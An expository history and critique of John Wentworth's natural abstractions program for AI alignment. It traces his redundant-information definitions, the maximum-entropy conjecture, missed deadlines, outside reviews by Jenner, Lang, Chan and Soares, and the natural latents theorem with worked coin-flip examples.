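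One commenter doubted that an efficient tool was possible, because searching a system for agents or abstractions looks like an NP-hard problem, and nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in every case. Many of them are easy in practice, but an agent may benefit from hiding, so the cases that matter most could be the hardest. Another commenter asked whether the same insights might help someone build an unaligned AGI. Wentworth answered that he had considered keeping the work secret, but thought publishing it was much better than leaving neural networks as unreadable lists of numbers.

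### The slow record of earlier work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, had worked on the theory of agency for years and made slow progress. Wentworth raised this objection himself, and answered that MIRI had mostly asked how to design an AI with particular guarantees and treated how agents work in general as a secondary question.

Wentworth's main example was MIRI's work on "tiling agents", which make copies of themselves. He saw these agents as a simple model of evolution. A researcher could add small random changes to the copies and check the predictions against real organisms. MIRI had instead studied formal systems that prove things about their successors, because it wanted an AI that could modify itself without losing its guarantees. Wentworth expected the more general theory to be easier to find, since biology, economics and machine learning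 offer plenty of data on real agents.

A MIRI researcher disagreed, and thought that MIRI had aimed at agency in general throughout, despite two almost complete changes of staff, and that its papers had focused more on AI than the ideas behind them did. In this researcher's view, Wentworth should therefore lower his expectations at least as much as if MIRI had worked on exactly his problem for half as long. MIRI had employed an average of about four public researchers in this area over the previous decade, so half that time amounted to about 20 researcher-years without a solution. The researcher supported Wentworth's program and did not consider this a large correction, since the problem might attract far more attention in the next decade. Wentworth accepted that some vision of a general theory had always guided MIRI, but maintained that working out that theory had rarely been its main goal.

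If Wentworth was right about MIRI's goals, MIRI's record is only weak evidence against his timetable, but that is no reason to expect a solution in ten years. Better evidence would have to come from the program's own pace, and its first deadline was six months away.

### Abstractions as redundant information

The summary that the Telephone Theorem describes can depend on the layers that the information crosses, so observers in different distant places might need different summaries. In early 2022, Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* proposed a definition that avoids this problem.

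He began with pencils. Someone who does not know that pencils have a graphite core can learn it from almost any pencil and then apply it to all the others. Similarly, any small patch of metal in a spinning gear is enough to estimate how fast the whole gear turns. Wentworth concluded that a good abstraction is information that appears in many places at once, and he defined it by a procedure:

1. Take a set of variables with known probabilities, and a starting value for each.
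2. Pick one variable at random and throw its value away.
3. Draw a new value for it, using its probabilities given the current values of all the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a very long time. The redundant information is whatever the final values still reveal about the starting values.

Suppose the variables are the genomes of many people. Where all the other genomes agree, a redrawn genome will match them. Where 10% of the others have a mutation, the redrawn genome will have it with a probability of roughly 10%. The procedure gradually erases what was peculiar to each person and keeps what human genomes have in common.

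In a small system, information lasts forever only if it is copied perfectly. Suppose somebody flips a coin and writes down the result. If the note is always right, the procedure restores each from the other, and the result survives indefinitely. If the note is wrong 10% of the time, each redraw multiplies the correlation with the original note by 0.8. After the coin and the note have each been redrawn ten times, the correlation is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01.

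In a large system, imperfect copies can last almost as well as perfect ones. Suppose n people measure the same stick, each with a typical error of σ. Each round redraws the length from the measurements, then the measurements from the length, which shifts their average by about σ/√n. The shifts are in random directions, so after T rounds they add up to about σ√(T/n). With a million measurements and an error of 1 mm, the average moves by about 0.01 mm in a hundred rounds and takes around a million rounds to move by 1 mm.

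Statisticians already use this procedure, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, to draw samples from complicated distributions. If every combination of values is possible, the procedure eventually erases all information about a finite system's starting point. The time this takes often grows exponentially with the number of variables, so large systems retain a lot of information in practice. Wentworth therefore defined his abstractions for infinitely large systems. The answer then depends on whether the number of variables or the number of rounds goes to infinity first, as the stick example shows. He left this difficulty for a mathematician to resolve, and said he was aiming for the level of rigour usual in physics.

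His main result is that any information that travels far is also redundant enough to survive redrawing. By the Telephone Theorem, information can travel through endless layers only if each layer contains all of it. When the procedure redraws a variable in one layer, the other layers still contain that information, so the new value must be consistent with it. Wentworth also sketched a proof that once the surviving information is known, each variable still depends directly only on its neighbours. Distant parts of the system are therefore independent given the surviving information, whichever layers are chosen. For an observer who knows the gear's rotation, the rattling of atoms on one side gives no further information about the rattling on the other.

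Wentworth wrote that the hard part felt as if it was over, and that abstractability, the first of his three sub-claims, was "basically proven" if the proofs held up. But he acknowledged that he had not yet dealt with the dimension of the summary. This is a large omission, because abstractability requires a short summary. A reader who reviewed the post made the same criticism. The main theorem starts from a summary that contains all the surviving information, and Wentworth did not try to show that a short one exists in any realistic setting.

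The reviewer also questioned where the variables come from. If each variable is already a pencil, the procedure will find what pencils have in common, but someone must first have decided which parts of the world are pencils. And if the probabilities describe an observer's uncertainty, observers who know different things might find different abstractions, which would undermine the claim that the abstractions are natural. Another reader pointed out that useful concepts like "it is nighttime" and "illegal" have no particular location, and suggested defining abstractions as the components of models that predict well. Wentworth saw this as the inverse of his own problem. He wanted to compute the abstractions within a given model first, and then work out which models fit a given set of abstractions.

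### The maximum-entropy form

Wentworth also needed a compact way to write the abstractions down, mainly so that they would be easier to compute. In May 2022 he set out a sharper version of his September 2021 conjecture in *Maxent and Abstractions*. If x is the detailed state of a system and s is its high-level summary, he expected that

P(x | s) = (1/Z(s)) · P(x) · exp(λ(s) · Σ fᵢ(xᵢ, parents of xᵢ))

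Here P(x) is the probability of the detailed state before anyone learns the summary, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each feature fᵢ depends only on one variable and its parents in the Bayes net, and the summary affects the details only through the weights λ.

This is a *maximum-entropy distribution*, the one that assumes as little as possible beyond certain known averages. Suppose someone knows only that a die's rolls average 4.5, instead of the usual 3.5. Many sets of probabilities give this average. The one with the highest entropy makes each face about 1.45 times as likely as the face below it, so a one has a probability of 5% and a six 35%. Because the average is the only constraint, a single weight, λ = 0.37, describes the whole distribution. Gibbs's description of a gas has the same form, with a weight for energy that depends on the temperature.

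Wentworth had two partial arguments for the formula. One uses the line of whisperers. Each listener's beliefs about the original message are an average of the beliefs the previous person might have held, weighted by their likelihood. Averaging probabilities can increase uncertainty but not reduce it. Some expected values stay the same along the line, so the beliefs should end up as uncertain as those values allow, which is the definition of maximum entropy. Wentworth confirmed this by computer for small systems. But the argument only covers information passing along a single line, so it can't show that the features are sums of local terms.

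The other argument combines the redrawing procedure with the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. It again assumes that the surviving information can be summarized in a few numbers. The theorem then gives the exponential form with local features, except for a limited number of variables. Wentworth also pointed out that redrawing and distance pick out the same information only in the ideal limit. He did not know whether they still agreed under realistic approximations, and he had no efficient way to compute both in a large system and compare them.

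### The missed target

In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, published on 1 December 2022, Wentworth wrote that he had hoped to have efficient algorithms for simulated environments by about the middle of that year, but that this "basically didn't happen".

He partly blamed having spent less time than planned on both theory and applications. He had accepted nearly every invitation to a conference or workshop in the first half of the year, which he now considered a mistake. He had also trained new researchers, mostly through a program called MATS, and written introductory arguments about alignment strategies.

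This can explain only part of the delay. Wentworth also wrote that a computational experiment takes him a few days to a couple of weeks, and that he was again waiting on theory. In September 2021 he had felt very close to a program that extracts abstractions from a simulation, and in early 2022 he had thought he had finished the hard part. By December 2022 he had a proof of the maximum-entropy form that satisfied him, but he had not written it up. His next step was to work out and implement the algorithms it implied.

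He did run two experiments but had not written them up. One used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off at each step according to how many of their neighbours are on. People who watch it soon recognise larger patterns, such as the "glider", a group of five cells that moves diagonally across the grid. Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade both tried to calculate its natural abstractions, and this "basically did not work". The failure matters because the Game of Life is about as simple as a simulated world with recognisable objects can be. Without a description of the method, nobody else can tell whether the failure came from the theory or the calculation.

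The other experiment used a network that generates images from a short list of numbers, and Wentworth reported that it "worked quite well". In a forum comment about what appears to be the same experiment, he described measuring how much each pixel changes when each of those numbers changes slightly. He then used singular value decomposition, as he had with the linear network in 2021, to find the main ways the picture can vary.

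When two networks trained on the same data produced roughly the same picture, that picture could also vary in roughly the same ways in both networks. Wentworth then compared separate patches of a single picture. The hypothesis suggests that distant patches should depend strongly on a few shared directions in the input and otherwise vary independently, and he found this basically correct.

Wentworth called this "rough heuristic testing", because he had not carefully derived the predictions from his theory. The two networks had learned to imitate the same pictures, so they would tend to vary them in similar ways even if they worked quite differently inside. This makes their agreement weaker evidence for convergence. Wentworth acknowledged that the experiment showed little about the networks' internals.

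About two years later, he explained that the 2022 result came from a small network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. He had counted moving anything in the picture in any natural way as a success. His later experiments with image generators went about as well, but by then he wanted to make specific changes, such as moving one person's head, and he judged the results much more harshly.

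### The schedule after one year

The update also revealed a private estimate from the year before. Judging by his rate of progress, Wentworth had expected the plan to take about eight years, with roughly three for the core theory and five for the theory-practice gap, though the two would overlap. The public figure of better than 50/50 was more cautious, because it allowed for unpleasant surprises and for people's tendency to underestimate how long projects take. His main estimates imply these dates:

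| Estimate | Made in | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient algorithms ready to demonstrate | December 2021 | By June 2022 |
| Core theory complete (3 years) | December 2021, privately | Late 2024 |
| A workable paradigm (about 5 years) | December 2021 | Late 2026 |
| Whole plan complete (8 years) | December 2021, privately | Late 2029 |
| AGI (median, 10 to 15 years) | December 2021 | Late 2031 to late 2036 |

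Wentworth judged that the work was on schedule or slightly ahead, with seven years to go, and he was a little more optimistic than before. An eight-year plan can still succeed after missing one deadline by six months. But the algorithms were the only result with a date that outsiders could check, and he judged the rest to be on schedule from what he called his gut feel.

In a comment on the update, Wentworth also gave a 20 to 30% probability that AGI was only about five years away. That would put it around late 2027, two years before the plan was due to finish.

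Wentworth thought that theory had gone considerably faster than he had expected and practice mildly slower. He called this pattern "a potential red flag for theory coming decoupled from reality", but the difference was small enough that he was not too worried yet. The warning was reasonable, because nearly all the year's progress was in mathematics that he had not tested on a realistic system. His newest idea was also theoretical. He suspected that "grokking", in which a network that has memorised its training data suddenly learns the general rule, is literally a phase change, like water freezing. He said he might abandon this idea within weeks.

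Wentworth was optimistic partly because he saw signs that the paradigm was already forming. By early 2022, he and two other alignment theorists, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, had all come to work on roughly the same problem of how to identify the concepts in a mind or model. When a reader could not find this problem in Garrabrant's recent posts, Wentworth replied that Garrabrant had published little on it and that he knew of Garrabrant's interest partly from conversations.

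Interpretability research was also growing quickly, and Wentworth thought it was approaching the same problem through experiments. With 40% confidence, he predicted that within one to two years, by late 2024 at the latest, the alignment field would work mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks. He did not think experiments alone would be enough, because labeling part of a network with an English phrase is of little use unless somebody can also state mathematically what structure in the world the phrase refers to. He expected interpretability researchers to accept this fairly soon, but by the end of 2024 he had largely given up hope of a shared paradigm.

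The prospect of reading a network's concepts also changed what Wentworth wanted to aim an AI at. In 2021 he had planned to aim directly at human values. He had mostly ignored corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it, because proposed definitions looked to him like a collection of unrelated tricks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had argued that corrigibility might have a simple core. An AI could discover this core by imagining that it had built another AI, possibly with mistakes, and asking how it would want that AI to behave. One reader found this circular, since an AI would use corrigibility for that purpose only if corrigibility was already a natural concept. Wentworth was not fully convinced either, but he now thought that researchers should look inside AI systems to see which targets those systems can naturally represent, and choose among them. His daily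 work stayed the same, because all of these targets still required a theory of abstraction.

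## 2023: Outside reviews of the theory and the research method

In March 2023, outside researchers published two detailed reviews of the program's mathematics. In *Natural Abstractions*, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan restated Wentworth's claims, wrote out formal proofs of two of his theorems and listed what they thought was missing. They had discussed his views with him in person and shown him a draft. Less than two weeks later, Nate Soares of MIRI published a shorter and harsher review.

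### Two hypotheses instead of one

Jenner and colleagues thought people often confused two claims. The *universality hypothesis* is that many cognitive systems, including people and AI models, learn similar abstractions. The *redundant information hypothesis* is that these abstractions depend only on information that appears in many places at once, such as the rotation of a gear. Either could be true without the other. People and AI systems might share concepts that Wentworth's mathematics doesn't describe, or the mathematics might define a specific body of information, but different minds might learn different parts of it.

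The reviewers broke these down into nine smaller claims. One is the background assumption that the universe allows good short summaries. Universality requires that most minds draw on the same small body of information, that this information divides into fairly separate concepts, that any general-purpose mind can learn those concepts, and that people and AI models both use them. Wentworth had rarely discussed the requirement that the information divide into separate concepts. A mind could track a gear's rotation speed ω and its temperature T, but it could also track only a mixture such as ω²T. Anyone can also estimate the mixture from any patch of the gear, so redundancy alone does not rule it out.

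The other four claims are that natural abstractions depend only on redundant information, that Wentworth's definitions capture this information, that most information is not redundant, and that noise, chaos and the local nature of physical interactions explain why. Wentworth now had two definitions: the redrawing procedure from early 2022 and the *minimal latent*, the smallest latent variable that makes all the observed parts independent of one another. He told the reviewers that he was less confident in these definitions than in most of the other claims.

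It was also unclear which minds the hypothesis covers. Wentworth's best guess was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which would include brains and trained neural networks. One reader of the review objected that a claim about "most" cognitive systems is hard to refute, because its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as an exception.

### Two proofs completed and two withdrawn

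Chan proved a version of the Telephone Theorem that covers the limit of a long chain, including cases like the strings, where no two steps match exactly. Late in the chain, the mutual information with the original message has almost levelled off, so further steps lose very little. This loss equals a Kullback-Leibler divergence. When it is small, listeners at different points hold nearly the same beliefs about the original, so their beliefs converge. Lang proved the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem and extended it to networks without arrows, though he left some technical conditions to be clarified.

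Wentworth also told the reviewers that his proof of the maximum-entropy form, his proposed compact formula for abstractions, was wrong. He had believed the proof in December 2022, but now gave an 80% chance that the formula was wrong too. The proof relied on a result he had sketched in early 2022, that once the surviving information is known, each variable still depends directly only on its neighbours. He said the proof of that result was also wrong.

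This was a serious setback for the timetable. Wentworth had planned to implement the algorithms implied by the maximum-entropy proof as his next step. Three months later he had no proof, and it was unclear whether the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem had much to do with abstraction.

### The missing theorems

Jenner and colleagues pointed out that no one had proved that different minds learn the same abstractions, that abstractions form separate concepts, or that redundant information fits into a short summary. Because the last claim lacked a proof, they rejected Wentworth's description of abstractability as "basically proven".

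Their appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, examines the Telephone Theorem as a case study. Wentworth had cited the theorem as a reason to expect distant parts of a large system to interact only through a relatively low-dimensional summary, but the theorem does not limit the summary's length. Wentworth's six-month report had also left out the loophole about constraints that hold only in the limit, and the reviewers worried that readers would miss it.

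Wentworth largely agreed and said that he had been overexcited when he made the "basically proven" claim, but the theorems were still missing. The reviewers did not insist on proofs, since whether short summaries exist depends on the universe we live in, and experiments might settle that more easily. Another researcher later added that a theory of what all minds learn should include a theory of learning, to show which abstractions a mind can acquire with limited data and computing power.

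### Infinite limits and finite distances

Jenner and colleagues argued that most interesting abstractions exist at finite distances, whereas the Telephone Theorem describes only the information that survives an infinite number of steps. For example, a gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but in another galaxy, noise has erased information about both the speed and the motion of the gear's atoms. The theorem therefore treats both as lost detail. They also argued that finite distances raise different questions, such as whether there are distinct levels of abstraction or whether each fades gradually into the next.

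Wentworth had told them about an unpublished result that applies to finite systems. The procedure starts with n variables that carry information about a target Y and removes them one at a time, always choosing the variable whose removal loses the most information about Y. The total loss cannot exceed the entropy of Y, H(Y), so at least one removal must lose no more than H(Y)/n. If Y has 10 bits of entropy and there are 1,000 variables, some removal loses at most 0.01 bits. Removing any other single variable at that step would lose no more, so whatever information the variables still carry about Y is almost perfectly redundant. However, they may carry none by then. For example, if a single variable contains all the information about Y, the procedure removes it first.

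Wentworth agreed completely with the objection and said that finite approximations had been a major focus of his work for the past couple of months. One reviewer replied that Wentworth's posts had made much of the theory seem finished, but that most of the work was probably in turning his ideas into substantial statements about finite systems. Wentworth answered that the reviewer's instincts might be better than his, because the finite case had been harder than he expected when he wrote most of those posts.

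### Choosing the variables

All of Wentworth's definitions start from a system already divided into variables, and the choice of variables can change the result. Suppose two particles move along a line. Their centre of mass varies by about 10 mm and each particle stays about 1 mm from it, and both quantities are independent and normally distributed. If the variables are the particles' positions, each position reveals about 2.3 bits about the other, so the system contains redundant information. It contains none if the variables are the centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Physicists use both descriptions, and Jenner and colleagues saw no principled way to choose between them.

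Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe provides a strongly preferred choice of variables. He argued that it makes no sense to use variables that mix five distant patches of space, because an agent's senses don't mix them. He also said that how someone describes the contents of a single patch doesn't matter, because the description doesn't change the information that the patch shares with others. A physicist who read the review added that researchers face the same problem in defining the branches of a quantum wavefunction, and that several of them also rely on location in space.

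This answer works well for an object like a gear, but it does not settle the question. One reviewer noted that physicists reasonably describe a large group of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which mixes all the positions. Many small local changes of variable can also add up to a global one. Another reader asked about the number three, which has no obvious location in space. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water are on the floor, nobody can learn that there are three objects by examining only one of them.

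### How minds store the information

Information theory measures how much information two systems share, but not how they store it. The reviewers illustrated this with a one-way permutation, a scrambling function that is easy to compute and reversible in principle but practically impossible to undo. If one AI stores X and another stores the scrambled version, their mutual information is as high as it can be, but a researcher who reads the second AI's memory can't work out X.

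This matters because universality would make alignment easier only if people could translate an AI's concepts into their own. Wentworth fully accepted the point and said that working on it had been his main project for the past month and would probably remain so. His published theorems, even if correctly proved, were therefore too weak for the use he most wanted to make of them.

### Whether the theory would help with alignment

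The reviewers agreed that abstraction is important for alignment and that somebody should work on it, but they doubted that other research had to wait for a theory of abstraction. For instance, people can do a lot of useful probability without measure theory, even though probability theory rests on it. The reviewers also thought a theory of physical concepts like "tree" was unlikely to quickly produce good definitions of "agency" or "modularity", which look more like mathematical concepts.

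Wentworth thought people would recognise the need for a theory of abstraction only after repeatedly trying and failing to solve the basic problems of agency themselves. He may have reached his own view this way, but that gives other people no way to check it. He was also more optimistic than the reviewers that a general method for finding good definitions would succeed.

Wentworth's reply on interpretability was stronger. The reviewers had argued that researchers understand a network's inputs, so they can work out what its internal states mean by tracing how it transforms those inputs. Wentworth pointed out that a neural network is already a fully specified circuit with known inputs, and that if those were enough, there would be no interpretability problem. The method had worked for small, simple circuits, such as the edge detectors in image networks, but quickly stopped working in later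 layers. One reviewer agreed with this but remained unsure how Wentworth would use a theory of abstraction instead. The reviewer guessed that researchers would first find a part of the network that qualifies as a natural abstraction, then identify it from a few examples. The program did not have a working method for the first step.

### Imprecise claims and few experiments

Jenner and colleagues found Wentworth's writing too informal. A claim with several possible meanings is harder to refute than a precise one, because a critic has to refute each meaning and a single counterexample may not be enough. Wentworth had written in 2022 that he hoped a mathematician would tidy up the details. The Telephone Theorem had by then been public for about a year and a half, and the reviewers were the first to formalise it fully.

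Wentworth replied that researchers should add formality only once they know the right kind. He thought academic incentives push people to make their work easy to defend, sometimes with formal details that don't match reality, while he was trying to find the right ideas quickly. He had kept his proofs loose partly because he did not yet know how to handle approximations. One reviewer sympathised and admitted to having added unrealistic formal details to papers, but still thought more precision would help Wentworth reach true results faster. The two withdrawn proofs support the reviewer. Wentworth had planned his next algorithms around one of them, so the error affected his own research as well as his ability to persuade critics.

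The reviewers were also worried that there had been no major experiment almost two years after the project began, even though Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly empirical. They suggested one that used the MNIST collection of handwritten digits:

1. Train a model that estimates the probability of any image of a digit.
2. Train a second model to compress each image into a label. The label should contain as little information as possible, but enough to make the pixels independent of one another once the label is known.
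3. Check whether the label records which digit the image shows and the style of the handwriting, and little else.
4. Separately, redraw an image pixel by pixel many times, using Wentworth's procedure, and check whether a six remains a six in the same style.

Agreement between the label and the redrawn image would be evidence that Wentworth's two definitions pick out the same information, and that people can recognise that information. The reviewers warned that the plan had serious problems. Training would have to enforce 784 separate conditions, one for each pixel in an image, and the label might store the right information in a form that nobody could interpret.

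Wentworth loved these ideas and said his own experiments the previous summer had been similar, though they had tested information at a distance. He said he ran experiments to find the right answers, not to produce an impressive defence of his ideas. He believed he already had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, much of it hard to show to others. For the remaining details, it was difficult to tell whether an experiment would measure the right thing.

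That is a sensible way to choose experiments, but it does not answer the complaint. In April 2021, Wentworth had proposed public tests of all three parts of the hypothesis. As long as he did not publish his results, including the failure with the Game of Life, nobody else could judge whether they supported the hypothesis.

The reviewers' last complaint was that Wentworth engaged too little with earlier research, such as studies of whether separately trained networks learn the same features. He did not address this complaint in his point-by-point reply.

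### Soares's review

Soares had hoped for a theory like Wentworth's before he knew of the program, and had worked on the idea at MIRI. He spent significant time studying Wentworth's version and questioned him throughout a journey of about 36 hours. Whenever he looked closely at the technical ideas, he found them "oversold and underwhelming".

He concentrated on a theorem about redundant information in an infinite set of variables. F is the information that survives the redrawing procedure, and f is any quantity with finite entropy that depends on the system. According to the theorem, once F is known, the variables beyond the k-th in any infinite sequence of different variables from the set give less and less information about f as k grows, and none in the limit. This means F contains all the information that distant parts of the system have about each other.

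Soares proposed a counterexample to the theorem, a sequence that repeated the same variable. Wentworth explained that the variables had to be different, so the theorem needed infinitely many of them. Soares then constructed a case in which the result for an infinite system was not the limit of the results for increasingly large finite systems. Wentworth agreed that this could happen.

In the example of many people measuring a stick, suppose the possible lengths vary by about 10 mm, each measurement has an error of about 1 mm, and both follow bell curves. Any two measurements then share about 2.8 bits of information. With infinitely many measurements, redrawing never changes their average, so F contains the exact length and the measurements are independent once F is known. With any finite number, however large, redrawing eventually erases everything, so F is empty and any two measurements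 still share 2.8 bits.

Soares thought this flaw was fatal to the theorem as it stood, because he wanted to understand everyday concepts such as windows, and there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth had claimed a physicist's standard of rigour, but physicists' equations often work well for finite systems and fail at infinity, whereas this theorem did the reverse. Like the reader who had asked about the pencils, Soares also suspected that the definition was circular, because someone using it must already know which objects are windows.

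He then turned to the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, and argued that its conclusion follows almost entirely from its assumption that a short summary exists. Such a summary need not exist even when there are few underlying parameters, although Wentworth had supposed that it would. For example, measurements from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, may depend on a single unknown centre, yet no smooth summary much shorter than the full list of measurements preserves all their information about that centre. Wentworth thanked Soares and called this "a great big gap in the current theorems".

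In reply to the published review, Wentworth said that his conversations with Soares took place when he was most optimistic about how widely his mathematics applied. He said he had definitely underestimated the difficulty of extending it to finite approximations, but he doubted that this fully explained Soares's impression. Another forum member, who asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two, had never felt misled, because Wentworth had always said that he had nothing very robust yet. Soares had allowed that Wentworth might have meant his theorems only as suggestive, but Wentworth rejected that reading when he saw a draft. The two men largely agreed about the gaps in the mathematics. Wentworth's claim that abstractability was "basically proven" is evidence for Soares's view that he had oversold it.

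Soares still supported the research, because he thought good intuitions were harder to acquire than caution about technical results. But he expected that any definition loose enough to include windows would also include a vast number of other abstractions. A mind's design, training and goals would then strongly influence which of them it used.

### Too many natural abstractions

Charlie Steiner had raised a similar problem in December 2022. As Jenner and colleagues summarise his objection, there may be too many very similar natural abstractions for the idea to be useful in alignment, or AI systems may not learn enough of them. Near-duplicates would matter when retargeting the search, because an AI might have separate concepts for what a user asked for, what the user would approve of and what would benefit the user. All three could be natural, but an AI that pursued the wrong one could do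 great harm.

One reply, *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, tentatively proposes that a concept is more natural the more strongly it is favoured by learning algorithms that can learn about the universe efficiently. Researchers could then look for the most natural concepts and ignore the rest. This would help only if the human concept ranked well above its neighbours, which a ranking does not guarantee. Wentworth had argued in an earlier discussion that people can divide snow into many finer categories, but that each category will still be unambiguous. Even if that is true of snow, it might not be true of what a user wants.

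In November 2024, *Abstractions are not Natural* argued that concepts also depend on the senses. A system that cannot detect colour will not form the concept "blue", and an observer with different senses could lack almost any given concept, even in the same world. This is partly compatible with the universality hypothesis, which requires only that minds be able to learn a concept once it becomes relevant to them. Someone who has never seen snow learns the concept quickly when it falls. But an AI with very different sensors might never receive the information it needs to learn a given concept.

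Steiner's objection was still unresolved in 2023. Wentworth's mathematics defined all the redundant information in a system at once but gave no way to divide it into individual concepts.

### What Wentworth accepted

Wentworth conceded that his theorems did not establish short summaries, that they left out how minds store information, and that they did not yet work for finite systems. He did not accept that the choice of variables was a serious problem or that he should have formalised his work earlier. One reviewer later regretted not making their main disagreement clearer, because Wentworth agreed with many of the individual points but still wrote about the program far more optimistically than the reviewer thought justified.

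Approximation was the most urgent of the problems he accepted. Every simulation has a finite number of variables, and real data fits a Bayes net only roughly, so a theorem that holds only in the limit can't be used to predict the result of any experiment. He needed a definition for which small errors in the conditions lead to only small errors in the conclusions, and in December 2023 he published one that allowed for such errors from the start.

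## December 2023 to mid-2024: Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell published the new definition in a post called *Natural Latents*. The definition concerns two people who make the same predictions but think in different terms. In the example that opens *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (May 2024), Alice explains a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob models the same list with a large neural network. Their predictions always agree, so no observation could favour one model over the other. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know when something in Alice's model, such as the bias of the die, must also be present somewhere in Bob's.

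### Mediation and redundancy

Let X₁ and X₂ be two observed parts of a system. A latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it satisfies two conditions.

*Mediation* means that once you know Λ, neither part tells you anything more about the other:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ)

*Redundancy* means that either part alone tells you as much about Λ as both parts together:

P(λ | x₁, x₂) = P(λ | x₁) = P(λ | x₂)

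A latent variable that satisfies mediation contains everything the two parts have in common, and one that satisfies redundancy contains nothing about the parts except what they have in common. For two distant chunks of a gas, the temperature and pressure together satisfy both conditions very closely. An observer can measure them precisely from either chunk and, once they are known, learns almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk by studying the other.

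With more than two parts, mediation requires all of them to be independent given Λ, and redundancy requires that leaving out any one part loses no information about Λ.

Real systems rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a system falls short with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, a later paper with the same title, give the formulas:

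- Mediation error: D( P(λ, x₁, x₂) ‖ P(λ)·P(x₁ | λ)·P(x₂ | λ) )
- Redundancy error when X₂ is left out: D( P(λ, x₁, x₂) ‖ P(x₁, x₂)·P(λ | x₁) )

*A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* restates the conditions in terms of mutual information, which is mathematically equivalent and makes both errors easier to interpret. I(A;B|C) is the average amount you learn about B from A when you already know C. The mediation error is then I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the information the parts still share once you know the latent. The redundancy error is I(Λ;X₂|X₁), the information about the latent that you lose by looking only at the first part.

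### Two batches of coin flips

Suppose somebody picks one of two coins at random. One lands heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. They flip the chosen coin in two batches, X₁ and X₂, and Λ is the identity of that coin.

Mediation holds exactly, because the flips are independent given the coin. Two batches of five flips have 0.59 bits of mutual information, which falls to zero once you know which coin it is.

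Redundancy holds only approximately, because a single batch can mislead. The best guess from one batch is the majority result. With five flips of the coin that favours tails, the guess is wrong if three or more land heads, which has a probability of

10·0.2³·0.8² + 5·0.2⁴·0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

So the guess is wrong about 5.8% of the time, and two people who each see one batch will disagree about the coin 11% of the time. With 25 flips, the guess is wrong only when 13 or more land the unlikely way, which happens about once in 2,700 tries.

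| Flips in each batch | Majority guess is wrong | Information about the coin from one batch | From both batches | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.28 bits | 0.46 bits | 0.18 bits |
| 5 | 5.8% | 0.76 bits | 0.93 bits | 0.17 bits |
| 25 | 0.04% | 0.998 bits | 1.000 bits | 0.0017 bits |

The coin is a natural latent to a very good approximation when each batch has 25 flips, but not when each has only one, because the second flip adds a good deal to what the first reveals about the coin.

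The total number of heads in both batches also shows which coin it was, but it is not a natural latent. If you know that there were 11 heads in total and five in the first batch, you know that there were six in the second, so the batches are not independent given the total. You also cannot work out the total from either batch alone. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about a die rolled many times. The bias of the die is a natural latent, but the exact frequencies of the results are not, because their last few digits contain information about individual rolls. They warn that most of the subtle mistakes in using natural latents come from details like this.

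### The theorem for two parts

The main theorem concerns two latent variables, Λ and Λ′. It has three assumptions:

- Λ satisfies mediation.
- Λ′ satisfies redundancy.
- Λ and Λ′ are independent of each other once you know X₁ and X₂.

The conclusion is that Λ already contains everything Λ′ reveals about the two parts. In symbols, I(Λ′; X₁, X₂ | Λ) = 0.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest picturing Λ as a pipe between X₁ and X₂. All the information the two parts share has to go through it. You can read Λ′ off at either end, so it must have gone through the pipe as well.

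Their proof combines Bayes nets according to a few rules. The "Frankenstein rule", for example, permits a new net that takes the arrows into each variable from any of several nets the system satisfies, as long as one ordering of the variables fits all of them. The new net's error is at most the sum of the old nets' errors. The theorem also has a short proof using mutual information. Let m be the mediation error of Λ, let r₁ and r₂ be the redundancy errors of Λ′ when only X₁ or only X₂ is kept, and let s be the amount by which the third assumption fails.

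1. Split the quantity in the conclusion into two terms: I(Λ′; X₁, X₂ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₂ | X₁, Λ).
2. The second term is at most r₁ + s. For someone who knows X₁, X₂ adds no more than r₁ bits about Λ′, and Λ then adds no more than s.
3. The first term can only grow if X₂ joins Λ′. It is therefore at most I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | X₂, Λ). The first of these is m, and the second is at most r₂ + s by the same reasoning as in step 2.
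4. The total is at most m + r₁ + r₂ + 2s. If all the assumptions hold exactly, it is zero.

Without the third assumption, Λ could include a random bit unrelated to the system, and Λ′ could record whether that bit matches some bit of X₁. Λ′ alone would look like pure noise, so it would satisfy redundancy trivially, but anyone who had both could work out the bit of X₁. Alice can prevent this by replacing her latent variable with a fresh random draw based only on the observations. In the coin example, she would ignore the real coin and pick one at random, weighting each coin by its probability given all 50 flips. She would almost always pick the right one. Wentworth and Lorell later moved to a deterministic version of the theory, in which the observations fix the latent variable, partly to avoid this complication.

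A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy, so it can play either role in the theorem. It is therefore the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, because every other variable that does contains its information about the system. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, because it contains the information in every other variable that does.

The first consequence answers the question about Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice thinks in terms of which coin it is, while Bob has no concept of a coin and memorises the whole first batch of 25 flips. His record satisfies mediation, since someone who knows the first batch can't learn more about it from the second. By the theorem, Bob's record must identify the coin almost as well as all 50 flips would, with a loss of at most 0.0034 bits. The same would be true if Bob used a neural network, provided the two batches were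 independent given its internal state.

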